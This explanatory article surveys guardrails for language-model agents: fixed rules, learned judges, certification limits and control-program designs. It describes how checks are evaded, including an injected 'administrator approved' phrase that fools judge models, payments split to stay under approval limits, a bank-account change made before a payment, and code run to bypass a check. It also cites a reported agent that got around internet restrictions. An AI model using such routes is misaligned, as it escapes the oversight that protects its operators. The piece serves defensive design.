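The first four take little work to build, and they were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Some of the missing checks were very basic. For example, the airline's cancellation tool would cancel a flight that had already flown, because the rule against this was only in the model's written instructions.

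The 74 percent figure covers 126 requirements, nearly half of which were written by language models. For the two policies written by people, the share is 86 percent. The figure counts every requirement equally, so the remaining quarter could include some of the ones most dangerous to break. It also applies only to agents with narrow jobs and precise policies. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a set of checkable rules that applied across tasks.

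### Requirements that resist rules

Hong and colleagues sort the other requirements into four groups. The first concerns tone, such as staying neutral about medical matters. The second forbids the agent from making things up. The third sets the order of a conversation, and the fourth depends on common sense.

The airline policy, for example, tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program can't reliably tell what counts as asking. The researchers suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", a stricter rule that a program can enforce perfectly. But a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" has asked for compensation and would still get nothing until someone explained the rule.

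Sometimes changing the software works better than changing the requirement. For example, if the agent must collect the passenger's details before the trip details, developers can split the conversation between two smaller agents and start the second only when the first has finished.

### The effect on violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues then ran the three agents with and without fixed rules. In both cases the model had the full policy in its written instructions. They counted a task as a violation if the agent broke any requirement that the rules could have enforced.

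| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no fixed rules | Tasks completed, no fixed rules | Tasks completed, fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52 percent | 36 percent | 48 percent |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20 percent | 68 percent | 70 percent |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21 percent | 59 percent | 72 percent |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23 percent | 59 percent | 67 percent |
| Medical with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62 percent | Not measured | Not measured |

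There were no violations with fixed rules, which was certain in advance because the same rules that defined a violation also blocked it. The more informative results are in the second column, which shows how often a model breaks rules it has been given in writing, and the last two, which show whether the agent can still do its job under the fixed rules.

The improvements for the car and medical agents are unlikely to be chance, but those for the airline agent could be, because it was tested on only 50 tasks. The medical improvement is also smaller when measured against an earlier version of that agent, which had two general-purpose tools instead of eight specific ones. That version completed 64 percent of its tasks, and the gain from 64 to 67 percent could easily be chance.

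Hong and colleagues found a likely reason in the run records why blocking an agent's actions helps it finish. When a rule blocked a call, the agent received a message explaining why, and it often found a permitted way to do the task. Without the rule, it would have completed the wrong action and stopped. AgentSpec may have slightly reduced the robot's success because the printed pouring rule ends the task instead of letting the agent try again.

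GPT-5 broke the airline rules much less often than GPT-4o, and newer models may improve further. That would reduce the benefit of fixed rules, but even a violation rate of 1 percent would be too high for a tool that can delete patient records.

### Learned guardrails

A learned guardrail uses a second model to judge the agent's actions. It can do some checks that fixed rules can't, such as spotting an invented answer. But it can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

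In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) measured this for eleven language models acting as judges. Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, but left the request itself unchanged. For eight of the judges, the share of harmful requests they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The payment rule would ignore such a phrase because it reads only the invoice number, the amount and the account.

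Ray also ran an agent 949 times with a learned judge checking its tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78 percent of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. A second judge blocked only 12 percent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. These results support Hong and colleagues' advice to use fixed rules wherever a requirement allows it and learned judges for the rest, but they don't prove that learned judges are always worse, since the two studies used different agents and tasks.

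### What a check before the action can enforce

Ray's main contribution is a theory of what any check of this kind can do. It builds on Schneider's classical result from 2000 that monitors able to watch and stop a program can enforce only safety properties. These are requirements whose violation always becomes visible at a definite step. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" is one, because the first forbidden message breaks it.

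"Every payment eventually gets a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive, however long it has been missing. Researchers later showed that a more powerful monitor could enforce some requirements like this by holding an action back before releasing it.

Ray argues that four features of language-model agents change this picture.

**Irreversible effects.** A check on a tool call has to decide before the call runs. Suppose every payment must be followed by a confirmation, and the agent proposes a payment. If the check allows it and no confirmation follows, the requirement is broken and nobody can reverse the payment. If the check blocks it, the payment might have been confirmed. The more powerful monitor avoids this choice by holding the payment, but a check that must answer immediately cannot. Ray proves that such a check can enforce only safety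 properties, and only those for which it can store enough information to recognise a violation.

An agent may pay any number of recipients, so to enforce a daily limit for each one, the check needs a running total for every recipient and day. These totals only go up, and Ray shows that a program can analyse rules of this restricted kind in advance. If a rule language also allows two counters that can go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Developers who want to check their rules for gaps and contradictions therefore have a good reason to keep the language simple.

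A fixed rule may depend on a condition such as "this email contains personal information", which a learned model has to judge and can get wrong. Any threshold for blocking then trades missed hazards against needless stops. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to define the best possible trade-off for a given amount of information. Adding judges that read the same information cannot improve on that trade-off.

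An attacker can use hostile content to influence both the action the agent proposes and the text the judge reads, so error rates may be much higher during an attack than those measured on ordinary requests.

### Two meanings of "certified"

Ray's title uses the word "certified" for safety, and he gives it two limited meanings. In the first, the check blocks every violation, whatever the agent proposes, as long as the check's conditions always give the right result. The payment rule could meet this definition if the accounts are correct.

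The second is a statistical limit on how often a fallible judge lets a harmful action through. Suppose a company wants at most 5 percent of an agent's sessions to include a harmful action, and each session has up to 20 steps. Ray's basic method divides the 5 percent by 20, so the judge may miss at most 0.25 percent of violations at each step. The company sets the blocking threshold using past examples of violations. The limit is an average over many sessions and many possible sets of examples, so it does not guarantee the outcome of any particular session. It also holds only if future violations resemble the examples.

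A certificate of this kind can be useless, because a judge that blocks everything also meets the limit. When Ray tried to limit misses to 5 percent, the method set all 23 judges he tested to block everything. The small sample is probably part of the reason, since he had 35 examples of violations and used about half at a time to set the threshold. The standard formula allows for one miss beyond those observed, so even with no misses in 17 examples, the lowest limit it can support is 1 in 18, or 5.6 percent. With a 10 percent target, one of the better judges missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of legitimate requests.

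An attack weakens the guarantee further. If hostile text can raise the miss rate by 2 percentage points at each step, the limit for a 20-step session rises from 5 percent to 5 + 20 × 2 = 45 percent. The company could set a stricter threshold to compensate, but it would first need to know the most that any attack could add to the miss rate. Ray's experiments with one phrase can only give a minimum for that number, because another phrase might add more.

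Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until an action is blocked, after which one stops safely and the other tries a new violation. Developers can't distinguish the two from records of unblocked sessions. In a comparison of 389 pairs of runs, the stricter judge prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was in use. The more lenient judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in use. Developers therefore need to test an agent with its guardrail switched on.

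### Sovereign Agentic Loops: checking the real system

A fixed rule can give the right answer only if it is given the right facts. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the language model never sends commands to the equipment. The model submits a proposal, and a separate control program checks it against the current state of the real system.

He and Yu built a prototype for managing cloud servers. Suppose the model wants to shut down a server that it knows only as "Node-A7x", since the prototype hides real names and addresses from it:

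1. The model submits the action, the target and a reason, such as high processor use.
2. The control program looks up the real server and checks the action against fixed policies, such as a ban on deleting a live database.
3. It compares the reason with current measurements. If the processor is only 15 percent busy, it rejects the proposal.
4. If both checks pass, it creates temporary credentials for that one action, carries it out and records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

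If any check can't be completed, the control program refuses the action, which is a sensible default for shutting down a server but not for adding one during a surge in traffic.

The third step catches mistakes that an ordinary permission check would miss, but a true reason can still support a bad action. A server may be 98 percent busy because it is restoring a lost database, and shutting it down would destroy the work. The policies would have to forbid that shutdown separately. He and Yu don't explain how a fixed check can reliably interpret a reason written in ordinary language.

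The researchers tested the prototype on 10,000 simulated proposals, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The policies blocked 93 percent of the unsafe ones, and the comparison with measurements blocked the other 7 percent. All 7,500 safe proposals went ahead. The checks added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The short delay is encouraging, but the perfect score probably means the safe and unsafe proposals were easy to tell apart. The researchers prepared both the test and the system, and operators of real servers would face more doubtful cases.

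### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Checking each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several calls, even when the facts are accurate. If the company requires a person to approve any payment above $5,000, the agent could still make two payments of $4,900 to the same supplier without approval.

A running total fixes this, as it does for a broker's capital limit. The second payment would bring the day's total for that supplier to $9,800, so the rule refers it to a person. An attacker could still spread the money over ten suppliers, so there must also be a limit on the total for all suppliers. Ray's analysable rules can express both limits.

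Other sequences combine different tools. In the earlier example, the forged email failed because the supplier's record still listed the old bank account. If the agent can also update supplier records, it could first change the account to 9902 and then make the payment. The two numbers would match, so the payment rule would allow it. Both steps are part of normal work, since suppliers do change banks. A rule could require a person to confirm every change of account, or block payments to a new account for several days, but someone would have to anticipate this combination to write such a rule.

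Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements in Hong and colleagues' study needed rules about the order of steps or the flow of information. This may be because harmful sequences are rare or because policy writers seldom think of them.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) takes a statistical approach. According to He and Yu's description of an earlier version, it models how an agent moves from one state to another and estimates the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe one, so it can intervene before any rule is broken. This could catch a sequence that nobody listed, as long as someone has defined the unsafe state it leads to. But the estimate can be wrong, so the method is less certain than a fixed rule.

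The explanations that helped agents in Hong and colleagues' tests could also help an attacker. If a message states that payments above $5,000 need approval, an honest agent can ask for approval, but a hijacked one could try $4,900 to avoid needing it.

### Routes that the check does not cover

A guardrail can't stop an action that bypasses it. He and Yu state that their guarantees hold only if every change to the system goes through the control program. They try to ensure this by giving no other component the credentials to make changes.

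The assumption is hard to satisfy if an agent can run its own code. Suppose the payment agent can write and run programs, and the password for the company's bank account is in a file it can read. A program could use the password to send money directly through the bank. The agent would never call the "pay supplier" tool, so the payment rule would never be triggered.

Developers can also check the code itself, as Wang and colleagues did for their coding agent. A rule that looks for the usual command for deleting files can miss some deletions, because there are other ways to delete a file and a program can assemble the command from pieces so that its name never appears in the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through a program would make their checks more accurate.

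Agents have found such routes outside these experiments. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got around restrictions on its internet access (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

The more reliable remedy is to remove the agent's direct route to the bank. The company could keep the bank password on a separate machine that only the checking program can use, and let the agent's own programs connect only to a short list of addresses that excludes the bank. A program that tried to pay someone directly would then have neither the password nor a connection to the bank. The company still needs to examine each address on the list, because a permitted website may forward requests to one that is not permitted.
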